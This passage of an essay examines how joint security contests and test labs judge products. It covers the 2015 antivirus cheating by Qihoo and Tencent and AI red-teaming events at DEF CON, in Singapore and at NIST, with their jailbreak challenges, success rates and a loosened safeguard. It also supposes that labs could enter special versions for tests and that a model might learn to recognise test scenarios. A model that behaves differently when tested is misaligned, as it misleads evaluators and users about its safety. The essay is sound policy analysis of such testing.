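Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reported that the contest ran out of slots for the first time in its history, and ZDI turned some entries away. It paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, according to Childs. For the next contest, in Cork, Ireland, in October, it capped entries at 80 and admitted only researchers who had already earned at least $15,000 from ZDI, plus up to ten newcomers. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) presented the limits as a matter of fairness, but they also mean that a product's results depend partly on whom the organiser lets in.

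AI infrastructure and coding agents were again among the target categories in Cork, where ZDI paid $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days across all categories (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). The large payouts still went to phone exploits, with $560,000 for Google's Pixel 10 alone (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). Oracle's AI database had withstood the only attempt to exploit it in Berlin. In Cork, contestants exploited both it and Codex on the first day (Antipov, 2026, *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database*).

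## Antivirus tests in 2015: a special version for the testers

Antivirus vendors, unlike the browser makers at Pwn2Own, had some influence over which version of a product testers examined. In 2015, three testing labs accused one of China's largest security companies of abusing that influence.

An antivirus program tries to recognise and block malicious software, or malware. A comparative test runs many vendors' programs on the same malware and counts how much each one detects. For its *File Detection Test March 2015*, the Austrian lab AV-Comparatives used 131,189 malware samples that were common on users' computers at the time, and left most of the programs' settings at their defaults. A program that flags every file would detect all the malware, so the lab also ran the programs on harmless files and gave lower awards to those with too many false alarms.

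In the revised March results, 19 of the 20 ranked products detected between 98.1 and 99.9 per cent of the samples, so a small change in score could move a vendor several places. A vendor could gain a point by using a better engine, the part of the program that decides whether a file is malicious. Vendors often license engines from one another. Six companies in the table used one from the Romanian firm Bitdefender, and all six scored between 99.6 and 99.8 per cent.

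Vendors generally pay to be tested. In *AV-Comparatives* (anon, 2015), a Wilders Security forum discussion of the March results, one user dismissed the lab as "no more than an ad agency". The fees give a lab a reason to keep vendors happy, but vendors would stop paying if nobody believed the results.

Certificates are valuable because few buyers can test an antivirus program themselves. Magazines also pass the scores on. Tom's Guide uses detection scores from the German lab AV-TEST in its reviews, according to its article *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 gave its antivirus software away, but it was trying to win users abroad and advertised its top rating in *Qihoo 360 Internet Security Receives High Marks in AV-Comparatives Latest Test* (2015).

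### Qihoo's two versions

On 30 April 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and the British tester Virus Bulletin censured Qihoo in a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. They found that every product Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. As far as they could tell, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. Users could change some settings, but most never do.

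The labs concluded from their test data that Qihoo's users were getting "a considerably lower level of protection and a higher likelihood of false positives". They did not quantify the difference. Qihoo also admitted to turning on detection of cracked software for the tests and directing the product's online lookups to servers closer to the labs.

The labs had help finding this out. Sources told China Daily that the investigation followed an article published on 20 April on a platform belonging to Baidu, a rival with its own antivirus product (He, 2015, *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations*). Its anonymous writer claimed to be an independent observer. A poster in anon's forum thread described a quarrel that began when the March results came out. Qihoo accused Tencent, another Chinese competitor, of advertising its 98.4 per cent as the best Chinese score when Qihoo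 had more than 99. Baidu and Tencent replied that Qihoo had entered a special version. This account is second-hand, but it fits what one would expect of a joint event, where every competitor has a reason to look closely at the winner's entry.

AV-Comparatives had disclosed the engine swap in its original March report. According to a note in the report, which a user quoted in anon's thread, Qihoo's entry "uses the Bitdefender engine but no QVM engine" and the results applied only to the version tested. Before the scandal broke, the lab's representative defended the test in the same thread, arguing that Qihoo offered this version on its main website. Another user had tried to download it and reported that the speed dropped to about 0.1 kilobytes a second near the end, so the whole download could take two or three days.

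Later that month, in a notice that Cluley quotes in *Anti-virus product caught cheating by independent testing agency*, AV-Comparatives described the version as "specifically engineered for the major testing labs", with limited public availability. The lab had known about the engine all along, so it had presumably changed its mind about whether the version was a real product. Its treatment of Baidu supports this inference. Baidu had also entered an English-language version with a different engine from its other product, and AV-Comparatives kept that result in the revised report, with a note.

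All three labs revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year. AV-Comparatives also suspended the company from its main public tests for the rest of 2015, as its representative confirmed in *AV-Comparatives Real-World Test April 2015* (c2d, 2015). The week before the censure, Qihoo's president had accepted an award from AV-TEST's chief executive at a security conference in San Francisco, according to a company press release that Dima007 (2015) reposted on the MalwareTips forum.

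### What Qihoo's defence answers

Qihoo 360 replied that it had "explicitly declared" the configuration when it submitted the product and that the labs had confirmed it. It left Bitdefender's engine off in the public version because most of its users had less powerful computers. Users could turn on whichever engines they liked.

The published note supports part of this defence, since it is hard to accuse Qihoo of hiding something the tester printed in its report. But the labs recalled that Qihoo confirmed the difference only after several requests for specific information, which fits poorly with an explicit declaration. The declaration also may not have covered every test. Tom's Guide reported that AV-TEST examined two Qihoo products, one for export with Bitdefender's engine and one for China with QVM, and that the Chinese one had come joint first in its latest round. If the labs were right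 that QVM was never turned on in any submitted product, AV-TEST had published a score for the wrong engine.

Even a full declaration to the labs would not have helped someone who saw only the award. Qihoo's point about slow computers makes this worse, because it means the labs tested a version that Qihoo itself considered too demanding for most of its users. Slow computers reasonably explain why Qihoo shipped the lighter version, but they are just as good a reason to have the labs test it.

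Qihoo also argued on Facebook that the tests reflected Western habits and that the labs counted legitimate Chinese add-ons as malware. It claimed that all Chinese vendors "make modifications to standard domestic versions for foreign lab testing". A dispute over add-ons could justify changing which kinds of file the product flags, but not replacing the engine.

Qihoo then withdrew from all three labs' tests, calling their standards outdated, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It had some grounds to question the tests' relevance to China, but it left only after losing its certificates, and a few days earlier it had been promoting an award from one of the labs.

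### Tencent's list of file names

Qihoo had accused Baidu and Tencent of similar behaviour. The labs found code marked with the names of test labs in all three companies' products. They found no evidence that the code gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and accepted both firms' explanations. Within days, however, they caught Tencent doing something else.

Antivirus programs slow a computer down, so labs also time ordinary tasks with each one running. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews in *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that Tencent's speed had improved suspiciously from one month to the next. His lab found that Tencent's product skipped any program with the same name as one used in the speed test, such as "AcroRd32.exe", the file that runs Adobe's PDF reader. The list of skipped names grew each month to include the programs in the next test.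 When AV-TEST renamed the test programs, Tencent's product became much slower.

The list also made users less safe, because malware with the right file name could escape scanning. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin told The Register that Tencent could have kept up with the tests because its software sent so much data back to the company that it was "very difficult to keep anything secret" (*Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*, 2015). The labs also revoked Tencent's affected 2015 awards.

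Qihoo gave the labs a different product from the one its users had, while Tencent gave everyone the same product, which behaved differently when it was being tested. The labs found the special list in all recent public versions of Tencent's software, so testing a copy downloaded from the company's website would not have prevented the cheating. Comparing the tested copy with the public one can expose a case like Qihoo's, but the lab had to change the test to catch Tencent.

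A product can also detect a test without using information about a particular lab. Commenting on Cluley's first article, the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev recalled an old scanner, Dr Solomon's, that treated finding more than five different viruses as a sign of a test and switched to a faster, less exact method. Bontchev said the scanner's creator was fed up with testers who measured speed on infected machines, but he pointed out that another vendor could use the same trick to flag every file as suspicious and raise its detection rate.

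Some people blamed the testing labs. A commenter called drsolly, who had helped develop antivirus software 25 years earlier, argued under Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* that the test was flawed because it didn't randomise file names, which would take seconds. He was right about the test, but that hardly excuses a security company for leaving its customers' files unscanned.

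### Remedies, and how they would work for AI

The simplest remedy for a special version is to test the public one. AV-Comparatives' representative wrote in *Testing bodies AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate* (FleischmannTV, 2015) that nearly all testers accepted only publicly available products, but that manipulation was still possible. Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* reported that the labs had received Qihoo's software from the company because it was hard to get outside China. Wherever the software comes from, a tester can keep the installed program and compare it with the copy that customers download.

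A tester has no such copy of an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, and can only send it text and read the replies. The lab can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters at any time, or for some customers and not others. The nearest equivalent to buying a copy in a shop would be to open an ordinary account, under a name the lab doesn't recognise, and send the same attacks to both the public service and the contest version. This takes many attempts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose an attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time on the contest version and 4 per cent on the public one. If attempts are independent, a tester needs about 1,140 on each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

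Even then, the tester would know that the two versions differ but not why. The lab might have entered a specially tuned model, as Meta did with Llama 4 in a public ranking, or the organisers might have asked the lab to switch off safeguards. In the second case, the results would make the public product look worse than it is.

Behaviour specific to a test would be even harder to rule out. Tencent had to learn about the tests from data its software sent back to it, whereas an AI lab processes every prompt on its own servers. If all the attacks come from one contest account and use the same few scenarios, the lab could easily recognise them. A model might also learn in training to treat such scenarios as tests, without anyone intending it. To match AV-TEST's renaming of its programs, organisers would have to reword their scenarios and send some attacks through ordinary accounts. Labs may suspend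 accounts that attack their models, so they would have to agree in advance to allow these attacks without knowing which accounts were involved.

Acting jointly also helped the antivirus labs, because if only one had revoked Qihoo's certificates, the company could have kept advertising those from the other two. Organisers of AI contests could similarly agree to share evidence and publish their findings together, but they would have to be willing to name a lab that may be sponsoring their next contest.

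The industry also has a written standard for tests. In May 2015 the board of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body founded in 2008, condemned both kinds of cheating in *Why we cannot tolerate unethical behavior in the anti-malware industry* and supported publicly stripping offenders of their awards. Two years later AMTSO's members approved a draft, *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2017), with sections on test plans, voluntary participants, and behaviour during and after a test. *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (Jacob, 2017) linked the draft to "several recent controversies in published tests", without naming Qihoo or Tencent.

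A similar plan for an AI contest would have to specify the exact model version, its hidden instructions, and the filters and monitors in use. The lab would confirm that customers get the same configuration and report any change during the contest. Outsiders could not check these claims, so organisers would need an auditor with access to the lab's servers and records. Without an auditor, a declaration signed by the lab would at least make a false entry easier to punish.

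The declaration would also have to appear where readers will see it. AV-Comparatives mentioned Qihoo's engine in a note, but the award circulated without that note. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* page lists one product as "Total Security (Default Engine)", so anyone who reads the score also sees which configuration it applies to.

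## DEF CON 2023: eight companies and anonymous models

The Generative Red Team Challenge, the first large joint event for AI models, took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. There, 2,244 people tried to make models from eight companies misbehave. The organisers published success rates for different kinds of misbehaviour but none for any company, so readers learned less about individual companies than they did from antivirus awards, which named the winners.

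### From cancellation to a White House announcement

Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded DEF CON's AI Village, recounts the event's history in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. At the 2022 conference, he had set up two image generators and shown visitors how to break them. He wanted to do something similar on a larger scale, with the vendors' cooperation. He asked for advice from Beau Woods, who had persuaded wary makers of medical devices to let hackers test their products at DEF CON. Cattell's early requirements included a coordinated disclosure process that vendors would accept, and locked-down laptops so that players would be less tempted to ignore that process.

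DEF CON's management was nervous too, because players would deliberately produce hate speech at a conference whose code of conduct forbids it. It told Cattell to come back when he had some vendors. A few were interested at first. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, people posted thousands of examples of its harmful answers without telling OpenAI first, and they did the same with other companies' new models. After that, Cattell writes, no vendor was interested. His friends at the companies understood that he was offering to coordinate disclosure, "but the lawyers and communications people did not". By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel.

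This disagreement inside the companies makes sense, because a public attack helps some departments and hurts others. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, later told CyberScoop that "one thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale". A safety team wants the data that thousands of strangers can produce, but a communications team has no use for it and has to answer for the headlines. Communications teams already had plenty of headlines to deal with in early 2023, and Cattell thought his group looked like more of the people causing them.

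The plan revived after Woods invited Cattell to Hackers on the Hill, where he met Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, who said he would get it done. In March they held a trial at the South by Southwest festival, where about 30 community college students from Houston attacked an open-source model. A software bug stopped the organisers from grading anything, but the students enjoyed themselves and several people from Washington watched. One worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which liked the idea because it fitted the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the administration's list of principles for protecting the public from harmful AI.

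Vendors now became much more interested, though none had firmly committed by the end of March. The White House's support also made agreement harder to get, because companies needed approval from the top to appear in a White House announcement, whereas their red teams could have joined a hackers' contest more or less on their own authority. Those approvals came in around the time of RSA, a large security conference held each spring.

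Cattell gives Carson the most credit for saving the event. CyberScoop reported that it took the White House's involvement to convince the companies. The order of events doesn't show which mattered more, because Carson's trial helped bring the White House in.

On 4 May, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) named seven companies that had agreed to take part: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere and Meta joined later. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives the final list, in which eight companies built the models and Microsoft took part in some other capacity.

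### Why the terms made entry acceptable

During the negotiations, the organisers also agreed to hide the models' names and to disclose flaws six months after DEF CON, through a process similar to the one behind CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Cattell does not say who asked for these conditions, but the companies presumably did, since he told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

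Cattell wrote that having so many models made anonymity feasible. Someone who reads a shocking answer from one of eight unnamed models has a one in eight chance of guessing the company, compared with one in two if there were only two models. Each company that joined therefore made entry safer for the others, which gave them all a reason to enter together.

Anonymity protected the companies in press coverage. One player got a model to produce a song in praise of the Holocaust, and CyberScoop could report only that "one model" had done it. Iyengar (2024), in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety*, described a chatbot that told a user it was not okay to be transgender. Neither answer was attributed to a company, so both became evidence about chatbots in general.

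The anonymity was less strict for favourable information. CyberScoop reported that Nvidia's model "included more protections" and that at least one other model was "naked", with few safeguards or none. It did not say whose model that was, and no company announced that it was entering one without safeguards. Before the event, Nvidia had announced in *Strength in Numbers* that players would test its NeMo models together with NeMo Guardrails, open-source safeguards that it wanted developers to adopt.

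Other companies also claimed credit for taking part. Stability AI's *Stable Chat, research preview and participation in DEF CON AI Village* (2023) advertised that its "best model" would appear in a "White House-sponsored" contest. A few months later, Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) cited the event as part of its external testing of Llama 2 and named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as fellow participants. None of these statements risked exposing a poor score, because a company could tell a government that thousands of hackers had attacked its model without telling anyone how the model had performed.

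Staying out, by contrast, had become visible. Absence from the White House's list didn't directly imply a poor model, as silence does to a buyer in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, because a company with a terrible model could enter without anyone outside finding out. But it could still suggest that a company was unwilling to let outsiders test its model. The audience for that signal was the government more than customers. On the day of the announcement, Vice President Kamala Harris was meeting the chief executives of Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss their duty to make their products safe, and all four companies were on the list.

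Meta and Cohere may have felt this pressure, since both joined after a White House announcement had named their competitors. But Cattell says the people who worked on the models at those two companies had wanted to sign on with everyone else, so slow internal approval is at least as likely an explanation. The announcement may have helped those people persuade their companies' lawyers, though nobody involved has said so.

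### What the players attacked

Players had 50 minutes at one of 156 Chromebooks to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could. The challenges included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, claim to be human, and describe a place that does not exist. Players submitted the conversations they thought had worked, and judges decided whether to accept them. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. Players could get more time by entering again, and the winner, a Stanford student called Cody Ho, entered five times, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023).

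The companies had an unusual chance to prepare. Rumman Chowdhury, whose nonprofit Humane Intelligence led the design of the challenges, said it had done so "in equal partnership with the LLM companies", the White House and civil society groups. The companies therefore knew what kinds of attack to expect. They could probably also recognise the contest's traffic, because the organisers needed access keys that the vendors would not ban when players broke the usual terms of service. Scale AI, which already stored similar keys for most of the vendors, ran the platform. A company could have given the contest a more cautious model than its customers had.

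There is no sign that any company strengthened its model for the event. At least one seems to have entered a model with less protection than a finished product would have. The organisers' final report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), notes that some vendors supplied research models with "little safety training". Others supplied whole systems with additional layers of safeguards. An anonymous company had little reason to make its entry look safer, and one that wanted to learn about its model's own behaviour had good reason to remove the filters. Anonymity may therefore have produced more candid entries than a ranking would have, although a company could also have sent a research model because it was the easiest to connect.

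### Three ways to count 2,702 successes

The report came out on 3 April 2024. ITPro Today's account of the findings mistakenly gave 2,702 as the number of "submissions" from 2,244 contestants. The organisers' slides of initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions, of which judges accepted 2,702. The slides put the acceptance rate at 45.39 per cent, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3 per cent. The higher figure would be right if judges had left about 430 submissions ungraded, though the slides do not list any.

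Players submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so the acceptance rate is the share of claimed successes that the judges agreed with. It excludes failed attempts that players abandoned, so neither percentage is an attack success rate in the usual sense. The slides contain enough data to calculate two other rates.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
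|---|---|---|
| A conversation the player submitted for grading | 6,384 | 42.3 per cent |
| Any conversation | 17,469 | 15.5 per cent |
| A single message from a player | about 82,100 | 3.3 per cent |

The organisers counted the models' replies as well as the players' questions in the slides' total of 164,208 messages, so the last row uses half that number. All three rates describe the same weekend, but a journalist could choose the first to alarm readers and a company could choose the third to reassure them.

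The acceptance rate also depends on the participant. Judges accepted 21 of Ho's 24 submissions, or 88 per cent, about twice the overall rate. Ho may have been better at breaking models, or only at telling when an attack had worked.

The published rates for individual challenges come from ITPro Today's article and all use submissions as the denominator. The numbers of conversations come from the slides.

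| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76 per cent |
| Invent a geographical feature | 1,069 | 61 per cent |
| Misstate or invent a law | 435 | 45 per cent |
| Treat groups inconsistently by overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40 per cent |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24 per cent |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20 per cent |

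Judges also accepted more than half of the submissions in the challenges involving the hidden credit card number and administrator access to a fictional company's network.

The models did worst on plain accuracy, which companies in 2023 could not fix by training them to refuse. They did much better on subjects that had publicly embarrassed their makers, such as bigotry. They also resisted familiar attacks well. Players tried one well-known trick 580 times and it never worked, while players who simply began from a false premise often succeeded. The trick had been circulating since before ChatGPT's release, so companies had had time to train against it. They had most likely learned about it from the internet and not from the contest, so its failure isn't evidence of overfitting to an event.

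The judges' standards partly explain some of the lower rates. One player got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this met the challenge of calling one group less valuable. Chowdhury, one of the judges, thought it did. At a trial at Howard University in July, Cattell had been unable to grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could sort the submissions but that final grades needed more than one grader.

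### What readers could not learn

Most of the players CyberScoop interviewed said the models differed significantly in their defences, and that a prompt which broke one often worked less well against others. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school or a bank would have wanted to know which models were harder to break, but the published averages don't show this. If each of the eight models received the same number of submissions on a challenge and judges accepted half of the total, the acceptance rate could be 50 per cent for every model, or 10 per cent for four and 90 per cent for the other four.

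Naming the models would not have been enough to produce a fair ranking, however. A bare research model would have ranked below a product with several layers of filters even if the underlying models were equally good, and readers would have blamed the model rather than its lack of filters. Some of the samples were also small. The overcorrection challenge attracted only 191 conversations, or about 24 per model if the platform spread them evenly. To help a buyer, the organisers would have had to name the models, specify which version each company entered and direct more players to the unpopular challenges. The companies might well have refused to let the organisers specify the versions as firmly as they would have refused to let them name the models.

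Anonymity also weakened the disclosure deadline. Oremus (2023), in *Meet the hackers who are trying to make AI go rogue*, reported that the organisers would seal the results for several months so that companies could address the flaws before the public heard about them. ZDI and Project Zero give vendors time for the same reason, but when their deadlines expire, customers find out whose product has the flaw. CVE entries also name the affected product. The DEF CON organisers delayed publication without identifying whose model had each flaw, so a company that had ignored every flaw for six months would have faced the same publicity as one that had fixed them all.

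The published dataset did not label the models' answers by vendor, so the organisers could not have used it to name any company. They gave the report to all their partners, including the companies, for review before publication. Its five authors included staff of two participating companies, Google and Cohere, among them Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Cohere's head of safety.

The authors stated that they had conducted the analysis independently, and their employers had less to gain from interfering because the report did not give results by company, so none had a score to improve. Company staff could still have influenced which findings got the most attention. One of the main findings was that "innocent actors may accidentally socially engineer the model" into telling them what they want to hear. The Qatar example supports this. A user asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest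 iron producer, which it is not, and the chatbot accepted the premise. The finding is useful and probably right, but it is also easy for a company to accept because it places some of the responsibility on users and none on a particular product.

### Did anyone fix anything?

The White House had promised in May that the exercise would enable companies "to take steps to fix issues found in those models". Just over two weeks after the event, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that the organisers would give the companies the data to improve their models. There is no public evidence that any company changed a model to prepare for the event, and almost none that any changed one because of it.

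The exception is an anecdote in Axios' *Hackers explore ways to misuse AI in major security test* (2023). Ray Glower, a computer science student from Iowa, said he got a model to explain how to stalk someone on Thursday, but the same approach failed on Friday. Axios suggested that the companies were "seemingly" updating their models overnight. That is possible, but the models were anonymous, so Glower may have been using a different one on Friday. Even if it was the same model, an attack that works only some of the time can fail on a retry without any update.

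Meta told the British government that its internal and external testing was "continuing to help improve our AI work". It did not name any flaw that players had found or any change it had made in response. Companies may have used the data privately, and it would be surprising if none of them had looked at it. Outsiders could not check whether they had by rerunning the attacks, because the published conversations did not identify the model each attack had broken.

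*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines DEF CON alongside five red-teaming exercises that companies had run on their own models. Every exercise found problems, but none led a developer to withhold a model. The researchers found no standards for reporting improvements, and often could not tell whether developers had dealt with the risks. This suggests that anonymity only partly explains the silence about repairs after DEF CON, since the other five exercises tested named models and their developers disclosed little more.

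Cattell soon argued for an arrangement that would leave companies less control. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed that a vendor should publish what its model is meant to do and that outsiders should report behaviour that falls short. If the vendor rejected a report, the person who submitted it could appeal to an independent panel. Once the panel accepted a flaw, the scheme would keep the evidence and retest later versions of the model, so that a vendor could not quietly let an old problem return. This only works if everyone knows whose model it is, and the 2024 sequel at DEF CON would test how many companies would enter on those terms.

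## The 2024 exercises: one volunteer, a regional contest and an unpublished report

Only one developer entered a model in the AI Village's second red-teaming event at DEF CON, in August 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, entered its language model OLMo under its own name, whereas the companies in 2023 had entered theirs anonymously.

Other developers did not necessarily refuse to take part. The organisers needed only one model to try out a way of reporting problems, and they planned the whole event in three months (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). Google, which had entered a model the year before, lent laptops this time.

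### Attacking the documentation

Players in 2023 could score with one bad conversation, but in 2024 they had to write a flaw report, which presents evidence that a model systematically violates its own documentation. OLMo's documentation was a model card, a public document describing the model's purpose and performance. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for best single submission and described it in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (2024). One of the card's claims, he writes, was that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

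One offensive answer doesn't contradict that claim, because the card allows for one in 20. If a participant asks 20 such questions and the true failure rate is 5 per cent, the chance of two or more failures is 26 per cent, but the chance of four or more is only 1.6 per cent, assuming the answers are independent. Four failures would therefore be decent evidence against the card, provided the participant hadn't left out questions that OLMo handled well. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so the judges could check for omissions.

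The judges came from Ai2 and from UL Research Institutes, a safety-science non-profit that worked on OLMo's safety programme, so the developer helped judge complaints about its own product. They considered whether a flaw was important, supported by the evidence and in contradiction with the card. Volunteers helped participants argue their case, but this was weaker protection than the independent appeals panel that Cattell and colleagues had proposed.

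Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant gave only one example of a known kind of failure.

The panel also changed the rules twice on the first day. It introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for evidence of systematic failure. Participants then began producing jailbreaks in bulk, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer, frustrated by the second change, then found systematic failures and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid out.

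Cost is enough to explain the tighter rules here, since 200 jailbreaks at $50 each would have used up the whole prize fund. But a company that wanted fewer flaws on record could tighten its rules in the same way. Shea-Blymyer reports that the rules also changed on the second day to require submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean.

### A filter set too loosely

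OLMo ran with a safeguard called WildGuard, a separate model that checks for harmful prompts and answers. While processing the reports, the panel discovered that the event's set-up was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected something harmful, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. Participants didn't know about the setting, but many of their reports reflected it.

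The mistake made OLMo look less safe than it could have been. In a ranking, it would have lowered the model's position, and any explanation from Ai2 would have sounded like an excuse. Because there was no ranking, Ai2's staff could describe the mistake as a lesson for other developers.

### What Ai2 risked

OLMo was the only model tested and was publicly named, so it was clear whose flaws the participants had found. The organisers released the raw data, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*, and the panel published its changes to the model card.

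Shea-Blymyer's winning report led to one of those changes. He asked OLMo for help with laws that didn't exist, and it summarised them. His first version used eight prompts, and the panel asked for 20 before it would consider a large bounty. The card now warns that the model may give professional advice by accident and is no substitute for a qualified person. Ai2 already had a document ruling out legal advice, but the participants hadn't seen it.

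The panel had corrected the card and left the model as it was, which takes much less work than changing the model. This points to a difficulty with using flaw reports to compare rivals. Flaws are judged against what a lab promises, so a model that refuses 93 per cent of the time has a flaw if its lab promised 95, even though a model that refuses only 60 per cent has none if its lab promised nothing. McGregor and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Developers would list the uses they consider acceptable, and everyone would treat the rest as unsupported, so a lab that promised very little would be telling customers that its model was suitable for few uses.

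McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. But the organisers' page for the following event, AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, says that findings from the first two events came in formats "difficult for vendors to use at-scale".

Ai2 had little to fear from bad results. The event's model card made deliberately unachievable claims, so everyone expected the hackers to succeed. UL's Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) supplied some of the judges, and its paper *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* predicted "a great many flaws" and commended Ai2 for taking part. A non-profit that publishes its models for research can earn credit by letting people examine them, but a company selling a chatbot to banks would have to expect its competitors' salespeople to quote the same 200 reports.

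### Singapore names the models but not their scores

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an event that autumn with Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that had led the design of the 2023 challenges. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models in person in November 2024, and 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. They worked in English, Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese, with Tamil added for the online round.

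The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which comes from the national programme AI Singapore. Their developers had answered an open call, as Chia (2025) reported for The Straits Times in *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*. Chia also noted that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were missing. The economists' argument about silence applies only if an audience notices who has stayed away. Chia noticed, and reported it in a national newspaper, but didn't suggest that either company had anything to hide.

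Google had several ties to the event. It gave a talk on the training day, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), and IMDA thanked it as one of the participating model developers. SEA-LION was also built on Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

The testers looked for stereotypes about gender, race, religion, region and class. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would and to avoid anything resembling hacking, so the event measured everyday bias more than resistance to attack. Testers could send at most three messages per attempt and scored the most points if they succeeded with one. When a tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, the model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name.

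Testers knew which four models were in the event but saw only code names on screen. Afterwards the national teams told one another which models had performed best, according to the University of Tokyo's report. IMDA's own report names the models but gives no scores for them, and instead breaks down the results by type of bias and language. Annotators agreed that an answer was biased in 49.2 per cent of the cases that in-person testers flagged in English, and in 67.2 per cent of those flagged in regional languages.

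IMDA said the exercise was "not a direct apple-to-apple comparison" because testers had used different prompts on each model. Comparing the results also calls for caution because each country tested only three of the four models, chosen partly by the languages they supported. The version names suggest the contest was uneven too, since Llama was an "instruct" model, trained to follow instructions, while SEA-LION was a "base" model, which normally lacks that training.

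But IMDA did compare English with the regional languages, where the prompts also varied, and warned readers about the limitations. It could have published scores for each model with a similar warning. It also had reasons to avoid a ranking. IMDA describes itself as an economic developer as well as a regulator, and a ranking would have compared a national model with three foreign ones. Developers might also have been slower to volunteer for its next exercise. There is no evidence that these incentives influenced the report.

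The testers' guide listed a version of Llama with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the University of Tokyo's report repeats this. A footnote in IMDA's report explains that the testing actually used a version with 70 billion. Anyone who relied on the Tokyo report would have attributed the results to a model one-seventieth of the size.

The press coverage made all four models look worse than the data did. Chia wrote that more than half of the 5,313 answers "generated by the four AI models" were biased. But the 5,313 were only the answers that testers had flagged in the two rounds, and annotators agreed with the testers about 3,222 of them, or 61 per cent. As with the acceptance rate in 2023, the share of all answers that were biased was probably much lower. The mistake favoured the companies that had stayed out, but did not favour any of the four developers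 over the others.

AI Singapore told Chia that its developers were studying the findings to improve SEA-LION. IMDA planned to turn the data into benchmarks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes its next challenge, in January 2026, in which people attacked simulated apps instead of named models. Erica Liaw, a manager at IMDA, explained in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that citizens have most contact with AI through apps. The change also meant that no company's model was being judged.

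### The report NIST did not publish

Shortly before the Singapore event, in late October 2024, hackers attacked four companies' products at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security held in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of ARIA, a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since May, NIST had been inviting developers to submit models in return for feedback, according to Mintz's *NIST Invites AI Developers to Submit Models for Risk Assessment Testing* (2024).

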